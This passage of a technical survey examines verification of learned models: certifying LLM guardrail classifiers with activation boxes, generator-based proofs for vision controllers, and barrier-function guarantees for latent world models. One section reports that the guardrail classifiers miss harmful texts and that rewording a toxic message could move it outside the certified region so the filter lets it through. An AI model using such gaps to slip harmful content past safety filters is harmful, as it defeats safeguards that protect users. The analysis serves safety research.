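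Suppose one paraphrase moves the text's embedding by 0.3, while adding "not" moves it by only 0.2. The difference between the squared distances is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05, so any ball centred on the original embedding either leaves out the paraphrase or includes the negated text. A region of another shape might separate the two. The calculation is exact for the listed edits but doesn't cover edits the designer didn't list.

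*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead assumes a link between geometry and meaning. These models embed images and captions in one shared space. The paper defines the strength of a concept in an input as the cosine similarity between their vectors, and certifies predictions as that strength varies. It follows from simple algebra that the strengths of combined vectors add up, but whether a higher cosine similarity with "fog" means that a person would see more fog is an empirical question.

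### Boxes around harmful activations

Kezins and colleagues applied the box method to guardrail classifiers, which screen a language model's inputs and outputs. They trained three, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each classifier condenses a text into one vector x at the last layer and calculates the score σ(w·x + b), where w and b are learned and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid function. It flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold τ.

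To define harm, they took 10,000 toxic texts from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset, and recorded each text's last-layer activations. They rotated the coordinate axes to follow the directions in which these activations vary most, then drew the smallest box that contains them all. The rotation makes the box tighter and leaves every score unchanged, as long as the weights are rotated too. In a second version, they grouped the activations into clusters and drew a box around each cluster.

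The check needs no search. If coordinate i ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ, the lowest raw score in the box is

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

Each term depends on only one coordinate, so minimizing each term separately gives the lowest total, z_min. The sigmoid increases with z, so the lowest score in the box is σ(z_min). The box passes if this score exceeds τ.

A two-dimensional example shows how the result depends on the region. Let w = (2, −1), b = 0 and τ = 0.5, so the classifier flags a point as harmful if z = 2x₁ − x₂ is above zero. Two harmful texts have activations (1, 1) and (3, 5). Both have z = 1 and a score of 0.73, so the classifier flags both.

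| Region | Lowest z | Lowest score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright box around both texts | −3, at the corner (1, 5) | 0.05 | Fails |
| Rotated box along the line between them | 1 | 0.73 | Passes |
| Any region that also contains a harmful text at (1, 3) | −1 or lower | 0.27 or lower | Fails |

The upright box fails because of an empty corner at (1, 5). If no text produces those activations, the failure is a false alarm, and the rotated box removes it. The last failure occurs because the classifier misses the text at (1, 3), so any region containing that text fails, whatever its shape.

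For the actual classifiers, the balanced threshold gives the best trade-off between catching harmful texts and not flagging harmless ones. The lower, pessimistic threshold catches every harmful text in a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. The two thresholds are the same for Llama.

| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, balanced / pessimistic | 0.48 / 0.13 | 0.37 / 0.15 | 0.80 / 0.80 |
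| Harmful test texts caught at the balanced threshold | 86% | 85% | 100% |
| Single box, either threshold | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Clustered boxes, either threshold | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful texts | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Gaussian-mixture coverage, balanced / pessimistic | 55% / 100% | 90% / 98% | 80% / 80% |

Kezins and colleagues conclude that all three classifiers have provable safety holes. They acknowledge that nobody can turn a failing point back into a prompt, because one vector compresses the whole text. As evidence that real texts can also fail, they cite known harmful texts inside the boxes that score below both thresholds. In one example, a list of sexist stereotypes is followed by an unrelated reply about news articles.

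This evidence confirms that the classifiers miss harmful texts, which means the single-box check was bound to fail. The box contains all 10,000 texts by construction, including at least one that the classifier misses, as in the last row of the two-dimensional example. Running the classifier on the 10,000 texts finds the same failures without a formal proof. The clustered boxes are bound to fail only if a cluster contains a missed text, because the clustering method can leave outliers unassigned. A more informative test would draw the boxes around only the correctly flagged texts and check whether the space between those texts is safe.

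### What the coverage figures measure

For the Gaussian-mixture figures, Kezins and colleagues fitted one or more Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions to the activations instead of a box, then calculated how much of the fitted probability lies above the threshold. A linear function of a Gaussian variable is Gaussian, so this calculation is exact too. On this measure, BERT looks much weaker at the balanced threshold, with 55% coverage against 90% for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama.

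The BERT experiment used a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix. The standard fit reproduces the mean and covariance of the data, so the distribution of z depends only on the mean and variance of the 10,000 raw scores. The 55% is therefore a bell-curve approximation to the share of those texts that the classifier flags. Counting the flagged texts would give that share exactly, and would also estimate the share for new texts from the same source to within about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence.

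The Gaussian approximation can be misleading. BERT's reported coverage is 100% at the pessimistic threshold of 0.13, even though one of the harmful texts scored 0.070. This figure must be rounded, because a Gaussian always has some probability below any threshold. For Llama, the distributions ignore correlations between coordinates because there were too few texts to estimate them all. Llama's coverage is 80%, although its result on the 100 harmful test texts was perfect.

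Kezins and colleagues also tested whether the boxes miss harmful texts, by building them from 9,900 harmful texts and checking how many of the remaining 100 fell inside. Llama's single box contained only 23% of the new harmful texts, although they came from the same dataset. Most harmless texts stayed outside. Dividing the box into clusters raised the share of harmful texts inside to at most 28% and let in more harmless ones. GPT-2's single box contained 83% of the new harmful texts but also many harmless ones, which gave it a precision of 56%.

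The paper attributes Llama's result to widely dispersed harmful activations and lists high dimensionality as a limitation of boxes. A rough calculation suggests that dimensionality accounts for much of the result. On any fixed axis, a new text from the same source has a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of the 9,900 earlier texts. Llama's vectors have 4,096 coordinates. If the axes were independent, a new text would fall inside the box on every axis only 44% of the time, however compact the harmful activations were. With the 768 coordinates of the smallest GPT-2, the figure is 86%, close to the 83% measured. Fitting the axes to the same 9,900 texts probably lowers the share further. A box in thousands of dimensions therefore excludes many ordinary examples of the class it was built from.

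Even if a box had passed, the guarantee would have been narrow. Kezins and colleagues note that kinds of harm absent from the 10,000 texts, such as help with weapons or self-harm, have no certified region, and that the underlying transformer remains unverified. The certificate also covers only activations inside the box, so it would still hold if an attacker reworded a toxic message to move its activations outside the box and the filter let the message through.

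### Learned sets of image changes

For images, a generator can define the region to be certified. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) wanted classifiers to withstand changes that nobody can write down as a formula, such as fog or different lighting. They trained a generator g on pairs of images in which one was an altered version of the other. For an image x, the learned set consists of all images g(z, x) whose latent vector z has length at most ε. Randomised smoothing can then certify a classifier over this ball of latent vectors.

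To avoid omitting real alterations, the certified set must contain a close approximation of each one, within some error δ. A theorem connects this requirement to the training of a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns to encode an alteration as a latent vector and to reconstruct the altered image from it. If the network accurately reconstructs a given pair of original and altered images, and its encodings stay close to its prior distribution, some latent vector within a calculable radius reproduces the altered image almost as accurately. The theorem applies to pairs for which the training objective reaches the required level, but it doesn't show that the network will reach that level on a new pair.

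Wong and Kolter therefore measured the error on test images. The average was 0.005 for blur, weather and similar corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, and 0.006 for changes in lighting. If these are mean squared errors, as their definition suggests, 0.005 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.07 per pixel value, or a Euclidean distance of about 3.9 for a whole CIFAR-10 image, which is about six times the radius of 0.64 in the earlier smoothing example. A real foggy image can therefore be close to a generated one by the standards of image generation and still lie far outside any pixel ball that current methods can certify.

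ε also determines what the set omits. Wong and Kolter tested radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the latent encodings. Even the largest leaves out a quarter of the encodings, although another vector inside the ball may produce a similar image. The learned sets were still useful for training. Under attack at the largest radius, a classifier trained on the worst images in the set was 55.6% accurate, compared with 17.8% for one trained directly on the corrupted images.

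*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) presents GCert, a framework that reduces the region to a line segment. GCert represents a change, such as rotating an image or opening someone's eyes, as movement along one direction in a generator's latent space, so the segment covers every amount of the change. A network built from piecewise linear functions turns the segment into a chain of segments, which a verifier can compute exactly. Yuan and colleagues train the generator so that each direction changes only one feature and small movements cause small changes.

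This continuity does not rule out omissions, although they argue that it does because a missed image would imply that two latent points produce the same image. A generator could connect an upright digit to one rotated by 30 degrees through a continuous series of slightly distorted digits, with no image repeated, and never include the true rotation by 15 degrees. The guarantee therefore covers the changes as the generator produces them.

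Yuan and colleagues ran 10,000 checks for each of four geometric changes, and every intermediate image had a position, angle or size within the allowed range of the endpoints. These checks can detect images that do not belong on the segment, but not real images that are missing from it. Yuan and colleagues also say that GCert cannot certify changes that the generator never saw in training.

### Generated images in a control loop

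In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using images from a wing camera. They replaced the camera with a generator trained to turn the aircraft's position and heading, plus two latent numbers, into a greyscale image of 8 × 16 pixels. Connecting the generator's output to the controller gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128, few enough to make verification feasible.

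The analysis divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering angles that the controller could choose in each. It used these bounds to calculate which cells the aircraft could reach next. It proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the initial heading error is reasonably small. From heading errors of up to 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds. Both results hold for images that the generator can produce.

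To check for images the generator omits, they calculated the distance from each of the 10,000 training images to the nearest image the generator can make. This showed that one candidate generator drew the runway only as it looks between the dashes of the centre line. Such a defect does not make verification fail, because removing images from a set can only make the check easier to pass.

After the first verification runs, Katz and colleagues noticed that latent values near the edge of the range often produced unrealistic images, so they narrowed the range from ±1 to ±0.8. Narrowing the range can exclude real inputs, so they repeated the distance measurement and found little change.

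The proof covers only the images the generator can produce, with no margin around them. The generator is unlikely to reproduce any camera image exactly, so a real image probably falls outside the proof even if it is close to a generated one. This matters because small disturbances can mislead the controller. Earlier work found sequences of image noise that steered the same kind of aircraft off the runway.

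Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, state the condition under which a proof for generated images would also hold for the real system. In every state and under all conditions, the real image must lie within a distance ε of some image that the generator can produce for that state. The verifier then considers every image within ε of a generated one. If the aircraft's true state is among those considered at one step, its real image is also considered, and therefore its next state is too. The same reasoning applies at each later step, so the proof covers the real system.

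The theorem is sound, but nobody has shown that its condition holds for a real camera. Ma and colleagues argue that enough training data and a sufficiently rich generator make the condition reasonable, but they report no measured value of ε. For their final guarantee, they sample 2,000 starting states and, if all of them pass, conclude with 95% confidence that at least 97% of starting states are safe. These figures cover only uncertainty about the starting state and don't include the chance that the condition on images is false.

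### Newer surrogates

Research since then has mostly improved the generators and the verifiers. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) points out how much the taxiing study simplified the problem by reducing colour images of 200 × 360 pixels to 128 numbers and replacing the original generator with a smaller imitation. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) verifies driving controllers over polytopes in a learned latent space, including versions for brightness changes and motion blur. It assumes these changes don't affect the correct action, which is plausible for mild blur but less so when the blur hides the road.

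*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) identifies a conflict between ordinary image generators, whose latent variables are meant to produce diverse images, and verification, which requires a tight set with a physical interpretation. The paper instead uses a generator that produces one image for each state. This removes the extra images but also leaves out all variation in lighting and weather.

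Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, represent variation in the images with latent variables for physical quantities such as lighting. The certified region is then a range of named conditions, so an engineer can see what it includes. The verifier lets these conditions change freely at every step, although they stayed constant during the training runs. It therefore also checks some implausible image sequences, which can cause false alarms but do not make its proofs unsound.

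The proof is most complete for the less realistic of the two image generators tested. The tests used a car that must brake before it reaches an obstacle, with distance and speed divided into 10,000 cells. For an older greyscale generator, the procedure settled every cell, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in each of the other 3,464. The previous method had left 38% unsettled. But on a standard scale of structural similarity, where identical images score 1, this generator scores only 0.449 against held-out frames. It reproduces the scene's average brightness but loses most of its structure. The paper's own colour generator scores 0.823, but the procedure has so far settled just over 80% of its cells, using a simpler perception network than the original benchmark.

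Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera it replaces. They also trained and tested the model only on simulated frames, so even the similarity scores measure only how closely it matches a driving simulator.

### Why coverage stays empirical

Ma and colleagues' ε is the largest gap over all states and all conditions. The largest gap measured in a sample is only a lower bound on ε, but the theorem requires an upper bound. Calculating an upper bound would require a mathematical description of every image the camera can take, and researchers train a generator because no such description is available. Averages over test images are weaker still, because one badly reproduced scene hardly affects them.

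A sample does support a statement about probability. Suppose an engineer measures the gap for 10,000 frames that were not used in training. If new frames come from the same source, each has a 1 in 10,001 chance of having a larger gap than any of those 10,000. A controller that reads 20 frames a second would meet such a frame about once every eight minutes on average. The frame need not cause an accident, but the proof does not cover it. The estimate no longer applies if conditions change, for instance if the lens gets dirty or the runway gets new markings. Katz and colleagues used images from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway and left other weather and times of day to future work.

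Verification failures are easier to diagnose for images than for text. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that when verification with a generator fails, a person can look at the image and judge whether the tested network or the generator is at fault. An unrealistic image indicates that the region includes more than real inputs, and the engineer can retrain the generator. Kezins and colleagues' failing points can't be inspected this way because nobody can convert them into text. Neither field has an equivalent test for real inputs that the region omits, because those inputs never appear as counterexamples.

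## When a learned model of the dynamics is only approximately right

The study of the taxiing aircraft replaced the camera with a learned generator but took the aircraft's motion from known equations. A robot that plans with a latent world model instead learns from recorded data how its surroundings respond to its actions. A proof about its future behaviour therefore also depends on Fidelity, the premise that the learned model is accurate within a known error.

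### Barrier functions

Many of these proofs use a barrier function, which assigns a number h(z) to every state z and is non-negative only at safe states. If the state moves with velocity f(z), then h changes at the rate ∇h(z)·f(z), where ∇h is the gradient of h. The barrier condition limits how fast h may fall:

∇h(z)·f(z) ≥ −αh(z).

The positive constant α is the barrier rate. Suppose a car must stay at least 5 metres from a wall, so that h is its distance minus 5, and α is 1 per second. The car may approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is 7 metres away, at up to 0.5 metres per second at 5.5 metres, and not at all at 5 metres, so it never crosses the limit. For a system that moves in steps, no step may reduce h by more than a fraction α of its current value.

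### Safety filters learned from a world model

Nakamura and colleagues learn a function of this kind for the robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets. They take a pre-trained image encoder and train a transition model to predict its output, using 1,300 recordings of the arm, 150 of them demonstrations that end in a spill. The classifier that marks the failure region, ℓ(z), is negative at latent states that look like a spill. On its own it comes too late, because a spill can be inevitable while all the sweets are still in the bag. They therefore define a safety value

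V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) },

where z′ is the latent state that the model predicts after the action. V(z) is the lowest value of ℓ that the robot will meet if it acts as safely as it can from now on. If V is negative, the model predicts that failure is unavoidable. If V is non-negative, some action keeps it non-negative, so an exact solution would be a barrier function for the latent model.

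Nobody can compute an exact solution in hundreds of dimensions, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate V by reinforcement learning on futures generated by the world model, a method called imagination. This lets the robot learn about spills without causing more of them. In use, the filter predicts the state that each proposed action would lead to, and allows the action if V at that state is above a threshold. Otherwise, it substitutes the action it estimates to be safest.

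They tested the method on a simulated car whose exact safe set they could calculate. The filter saw only images and the car's heading, and it misjudged 2.4% of states, compared with 1.9% for a filter that received the true state. It kept the car safe for 240 of 250 starting states, and the other filter did so for 246. In a simulated task of lifting a block from between two others, a block fell in 20% of runs, down from 36%. The 63.6% reduction in spills on the real arm was from 11 in 15 runs to 4, and three of those four lost a single sweet.

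The filter still worked with bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the original ones, but that the transition model had only learned how one kind of bag moves. If so, Fidelity failed even though the encoder worked. They do not claim a formal guarantee for the filter, because the world model, the classifier and V can all contain errors, and they leave open how these errors combine.

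### From the latent model to the real system

Lutkus and colleagues solve part of this problem. They assume that h is a valid barrier function for the latent model and examine how an error in the model affects the safety guarantee. Let f(x) be the true velocity of the physical state x under the controller, and let f_z(E(x)) be the latent velocity the model predicts. The encoder's matrix of derivatives, J(x), converts a physical velocity into a latent one.

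The forward conjugacy error compares the two motions in the latent space. It is the largest value of

‖J(x)f(x) − f_z(E(x))‖

over the physical states in the domain. The backward conjugacy error compares them in the physical space and is the largest value of

‖f(x) − J(x)⁺f_z(E(x))‖.

Here J⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which returns the smallest physical velocity that would produce a given latent velocity. A bound on either error is enough for the theorem, but the backward error is often much harder to keep small. Suppose an encoder keeps only the relative position of two cars, and both drive in the same direction at speed 1. The latent state stays constant, and a model that predicts this has no forward error. Its backward error is about 1.4, because the prediction leaves out the cars' shared motion.

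The theorem also needs a definition of safety in the latent space. Lutkus and colleagues use the induced latent safe set, which is the set of all latent points that no unsafe physical state maps to. If even one unsafe state maps to a latent point, that point is excluded, along with any safe states that map to it. Any physical state that maps into the set is certainly safe.

Let h̄(x) = h(E(x)) be the barrier function applied to the encoded physical state, let ε bound the forward error, and let L bound the length of the gradient ∇h. The derivation has four steps.

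1. The encoded state really moves with velocity J(x)f(x). This equals the model's prediction plus an error vector e no longer than ε.
2. The rate of change of h̄ is therefore ∇h·f_z + ∇h·e.
3. The first term is at least −αh̄, because h is a barrier function for the model. The second is at least −Lε, because a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths.
4. The rate is thus at least −αh̄ − Lε, which equals −α(h̄ + Lε/α).

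The result is the ordinary barrier condition for the shifted function h̄ + Lε/α. If this function starts non-negative, it stays non-negative, so the real system may cross the model's boundary, but h̄ never falls below −Lε/α. The real system is safe if every latent point with h ≥ −Lε/α lies in the induced latent safe set. The same result holds with a bound on the backward error if L bounds the gradient of h̄, which includes how much the encoder stretches distances.

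With L = 1 and ε = 0.2, the margin is 0.05 at α = 4 and 0.2 at α = 1. However, a larger α requires the controller to push the state back more abruptly once it has crossed the boundary, which limits how large a designer can make α. In one of the paper's examples, the motor speed guaranteed to be sufficient increases with α.

The overshoot doesn't accumulate, since the required push grows as the state strays further. The method in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) has no such restoring term. Kwon and colleagues define the barrier as the safety budget an agent has left minus its predicted future costs. They prove that one step reduces this margin by at most Lε plus the error of the cost estimate. At 0.01 per step, these losses could use up one unit of budget in 100 steps, and they state that their bound does not certify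 safety over a whole run.

### Steep barriers

A large L is as damaging as a large ε, and the learned filters described above tend to have one. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, trace this to the classifier ℓ, which jumps from one extreme to the other at the edge of the failure region. They prove that the Lipschitz constant of V is at most the constant of ℓ times

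max{ 1, (1 − β)/(1 − βL_f) }.

Here β is the discount factor used in learning V, and L_f is the most by which one step of the dynamics can multiply the distance between two states. The result requires βL_f to be below 1, which rules out systems that quickly amplify small differences. Even then, the factor can be large, for example 20 when β = 0.95 and L_f = 1.05.

Suppose V ranges from −1 to 1, L = 20, ε = 0.02 and α = 0.3. The margin is then 1.33. Every latent state satisfies V ≥ −1.33, so the transfer theorem does not exclude any state.

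Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues reduced the steepness by penalising large gradients when they trained the classifier. In a car simulation, this cut the largest jump of ℓ in one time step from 1.2 to 0.17 without additional labels. They aimed for gentler intervention rather than a smaller margin, and achieved it. On the task with the sweets, their filter and an older one that switches abruptly to the safest action both prevented every spill, but the arm completed 80% of runs with the new filter and only 38% with the older one. The researchers make no formal guarantee either.

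### The theorem in two examples

Lutkus and colleagues tested the barrier theorem on a controlled car that must avoid another car driving at constant velocity. They wrote the encoder by hand, reducing the six-number state to the cars' relative position and the controlled car's heading. The latent model is exact except for an unknown disturbance of strength at most 1, so ε = 1. The function h is the distance between the cars minus a chosen limit, so L = 1. With α = 2, the margin is 0.5, so the controller has to aim for a distance of 5 to guarantee 4.5. In simulation, the cars stayed at least 4.5 apart even when the disturbance pushed them together at full strength.

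The example confirms the arithmetic but does not include a learned model. The bound on ε was an assumption about the disturbance, so nobody had to determine how large a neural network's error could be.

The second example, a cart that must balance a pole, does use a learned model. An encoder compresses the four numbers that describe the system into two. The certificate is a Lyapunov function, a non-negative function V that shrinks as the system settles. This V is unrelated to the safety value. In the latent model, each step multiplies V by at most ρ. In the real system, the model's error can add up to Lε per step, so V is only guaranteed to settle below Lε/(1 − ρ).

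With L = 25.60, ε = 0.0183 and ρ = 0.85, this level is 3.13. The analysis covers starting states with V up to 6.71, so the guaranteed improvement is modest. Calculating the error's effect on V directly, instead of using the bound Lε, gives a level of 1.93. In simulation, the cart and pole settled completely.

The guarantee is sensitive to ε because the formula multiplies it by about 171. If the true worst-case error were 0.039 instead of 0.0183, the bound would reach 6.71 and the theorem would no longer guarantee anything. Lutkus and colleagues estimated the error on a grid of states, which they acknowledge does not rigorously verify the system. They present the example as an illustration of how to apply the theorem.

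A low V also does not by itself show that the pole is upright, because the encoder maps some physical states far from balance to the same latent point as perfect balance. The simulated system returned to balance from those states too, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

### Bounds on expected reward

Reinforcement learning has a similar result for systems that pursue a reward instead of staying inside a set. The value of a policy is its expected total reward, with each further step into the future discounted by a factor β below 1. A latent model can predict the wrong reward, and it can predict the wrong next state. *DeepMDP* (2019), by Gelada and colleagues, bounds the combined effect. If M is the Lipschitz constant of the policy's value in the latent model, the average gap between true and modelled value is at most

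(reward error + β × M × transition error)/(1 − β).

The transition error is a Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the predicted next states would have to move to match the true ones. If a prediction is off by some distance, the value changes by at most M times that distance. Dividing by 1 − β sums the discounted errors over all future steps.

With both errors at 0.01 and M = 10, the bound is 1.0 at β = 0.9 and 10.9 at β = 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible value also rises, from 10 to 100, so the bound is about a tenth of it in both cases.

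But M usually grows as well. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) restates the formula for M. If the reward changes by at most K_R per unit of latent distance and one step stretches distances by a factor of at most K_P, then M can be as large as K_R/(1 − βK_P), which is 1/(1 − β) when both constants are 1.

| β | Largest possible value | Bound with M fixed at 10 | Bound with M = 1/(1 − β) |
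|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10.9 | 100 |

In the last case the bound equals the whole range of possible values and is useless, although the model's errors are still only 0.01.

This version of the bound uses errors averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in the long run. An engineer can estimate these averages by running the policy, which is a great practical advantage over a worst case. But averaging is a weakness for safety, as it is with knowledge continuity, because a rare but dangerous state hardly affects the average. Measuring the errors also means running the policy before anyone knows it is safe, and a new policy needs a new measurement because it visits different states.

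### Finding the worst-case error

The barrier theorem requires a bound on the model's largest error over all physical states whose latent points lie in the domain. An engineer can check the barrier condition in the small latent space, but compressing the state doesn't make the error easier to bound, because the bound must cover the full space. A grid with ten points per axis has 10,000 points for the four-dimensional state of the cart and pole, and 10^26 for a system with 26 dimensions. A camera image has thousands of dimensions. As with the image generators, measurements give only a lower bound on the largest error unless there is also a limit on how much the error can change between grid points. Training doesn't provide an upper bound either, because it minimises an average error.

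Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, 2025) come closest to replacing the grid with a proof. They point out that the theory of Lutkus and colleagues has no sound method for defining the latent domain. Their own encoder has a restricted, convex structure, so they can enclose an obstacle's latent image by encoding sample points and adding a calculated margin.

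Physical states that share a latent point can move to different latent points, so their model predicts a set of successors. It uses Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that provides an error bound with each prediction. They divide the latent space into cells and connect each cell to every cell that the predicted set, enlarged by the error bound, can touch. If every path from a cell reaches the goal and avoids the obstacles, so does every real trajectory that starts in that cell.

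In the largest test, a robot steered by a neural network had to reach a goal using 24 distance readings. Its state had 26 dimensions, which the encoder reduced to two. The method verified about 48% of the latent space. In a smaller test with six dimensions and no obstacle, it verified the entire latent space. A similar analysis in the original six dimensions ran for 51 minutes and verified only the states already inside the goal.

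The proof's stated confidence of at least 99.99% covers the sampling of regions but not the error bound on the dynamics. That bound assumes that the true dynamics belong to a particular class of smooth functions and that their size in that class has a known limit. Reed and colleagues argue that the dynamics belong to a suitable class because they are continuous. Continuity is necessary but not sufficient, since many continuous functions are too rough to belong to the class. The robot's dynamics may not be continuous either, because a distance reading jumps when the beam passes the edge of an obstacle. Reed and colleagues also suggest estimating a Lipschitz constant from samples as one way to obtain the limit, which brings back the difficulty with the grid. The method is an advance for systems known to be smooth, but for others its error bound is still an assumption.

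### Models that are confidently wrong

Gaps in the training data can make a filter either too cautious or too permissive. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a car's world model without any right turns, the filter marked states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle, which is inconvenient but safe. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy give an example of the opposite error. Their training data never show a car entering one of the failure regions, and when they used the model to predict such an entry, the imagined car jumped out of the region to a safe place. A filter that learns from these predictions will treat driving into the region as harmless.

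One remedy is to train several predictors of the next latent state and measure how much they disagree. Disagreement above a threshold is itself treated as a failure, so the safety value steers the robot away from situations outside what the model has learned. In a simulated task of pulling the middle block from a stack, the robot failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with the ordinary latent filter and 20% with the filter that accounts for disagreement.

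Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal calibration, which gives a statistical guarantee that transitions like those in the training data will rarely exceed it. This limits false alarms but not missed hazards. They also note that the model can be wrong even in familiar situations.

Disagreement among predictors is a poor measure of error when they all make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The predictors had all learned the old speed, so their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed.

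Cao and Bansal measure the error directly instead. At each step, their filter compares the latent state that the model predicted with the one that the encoder infers from the new observation. It uses recent errors to set the radius of a ball around the next predicted state, then bases its decision on the state in that ball with the lowest safety value. In the slippery zone, the measured error rose at once and the filter steered the car away in time.

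They also compared filters in 480 runs with a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato into a bin. When the world model received outdated images, their filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best competing filter. But in a simulated task with similar disturbances, the filter from Seo and colleagues had the lowest failure rate, although it often stopped the robot from finishing.

Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the error exceeds the radius, but it is weak at the settings they used. For a ten-second, 150-step run of the real arm, the theorem gives a 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius in at most 56% of the steps. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, but the filter's interventions can make them differ.

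Even a tight bound of this kind would not supply the ε that the barrier theorem requires, because the theorem allows no exceptions and a single large error could cause an accident. The filter also reacts only after an error has occurred, so it cannot allow for the first slip on an unexpected patch of ice. The encoder takes the model's prediction as an input, so if the prediction is wrong, the inferred state may be wrong in the same direction, and the measured error will then be too small.

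## When the encoder merges safe and unsafe states

If the encoder drops the information that separates a dangerous physical state from a safe one, a world model can predict its own latent state perfectly and still give no warning of danger. The barrier theorem excludes every latent point that an unsafe state maps to, so if the encoder loses enough information that every latent point has an unsafe state mapped to it, no points remain. *Latent Safety Filters*, by Mootz and colleagues, works out when a latent certificate is still possible and how much margin it needs.

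### One verdict per fibre

If an encoder keeps a car's position and drops its speed, each fibre (the physical states that share a latent point z) contains one position at every possible speed. A safety certificate only has to cover the reachable states in the fibre, which are those the system can get into from its permitted starting states under its controller. If the car can't exceed 50 km/h, the certificate doesn't have to cover it at 100 km/h.

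A filter computed from z alone gives the same verdict for every state in a fibre. If E(x) = E(x′), then g(E(x)) = g(E(x′)) for every function g, so with the encoder fixed, a larger classifier or more training data cannot separate x from x′. When a fibre contains both a safe and an unsafe state, the filter must misclassify one of them.

Let s(x) be the true safety of a physical state x, non-negative exactly when x is safe. At each latent state, a certificate h can't exceed the lowest value of s among the reachable physical states that the encoder maps there. This limit may be far below the true safety of some of those states if the encoder drops the car's speed, but dropping only its colour loses nothing because s doesn't depend on colour.

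### A perfect model with no certificate

Mootz and colleagues show how bad this can get with a system of two variables. The encoder keeps x₁ and drops x₂, so z = x₁. In a slightly simplified form, the variables change at these rates:

- x₁ changes at the rate u + c·x₂, where u is the controller's action.
- x₂ changes at the rate x₁ − a·x₂.

The constant c sets how strongly the hidden variable affects the visible one. The constant a sets whether the hidden variable decays (a > 0) or grows (a < 0) on its own. True safety is s = 1 − x₁ − ℓx₂, with ℓ positive, so a large x₂ is dangerous.

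Suppose c = 0, a = −1, ℓ = 0.5 and the control input u is always 0. The latent model, in which z changes at the rate u, is then exact, with a conjugacy error of zero, and h(z) = 1 − z is a valid barrier function for it. If x₁ starts at 0, it stays there, and x₂ grows in proportion to eᵗ. The table compares two runs that differ only in the starting value of x₂.

| Time | Latent z | Barrier 1 − z | True safety if x₂ starts at 0 | True safety if x₂ starts at 0.1 |
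|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.73 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1,100 |

A different latent function would not help, because no certificate exists for this system. Any certificate h would have a fixed value at z = 0, and that value could not exceed the true safety of any reachable state on the fibre. If the value were −1,000, the second run would break this condition by time 10, when its true safety has reached −1,100. The same argument rules out any other value, because the run's safety eventually falls below it.

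The impossibility extends to runtime monitors. A monitor that works from latents and actions computes its output from the history of z and u, which is identical in the two runs. Even with unlimited memory, it raises the alarm in both runs or in neither, although only one is dangerous. This rules out every check on the latent model's prediction error, including those based on disagreement among several predictors or on recently observed errors, because the error is exactly zero throughout.

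Trying out actions doesn't help either. An action changes x₁, which affects x₂, but when c = 0, x₂ has no effect on x₁. Both runs therefore have the same visible response to a test action, while the gap between their hidden variables keeps growing.

This is consistent with the barrier theorem. Every fibre here contains states with x₂ large enough to be unsafe, so the induced latent safe set is empty and there are no latent states to certify as safe.

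### What each condition contributes

The example combines three conditions: the dropped variable is hidden from the latent state, it is unstable, and true safety falls without limit as the variable grows. Changing any one of them can restore a certificate or at least a way to detect the danger.

If c is not zero, the hidden variable x₂ affects the rate of change of z, so an observer can recover it from x₂ = (rate of change of z − u)/c. The closer c is to zero, the more this estimate amplifies measurement errors. With c = 0.01, an error of 0.01 in the measured rate becomes an error of 1 in x₂, which changes the true safety by 0.5.

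If a is positive, x₂ stays within a band whose width depends on its starting range and on how strongly x₁ drives it. True safety can then be lower than the safety estimated from the latent state by only a bounded amount, which a large enough margin covers.

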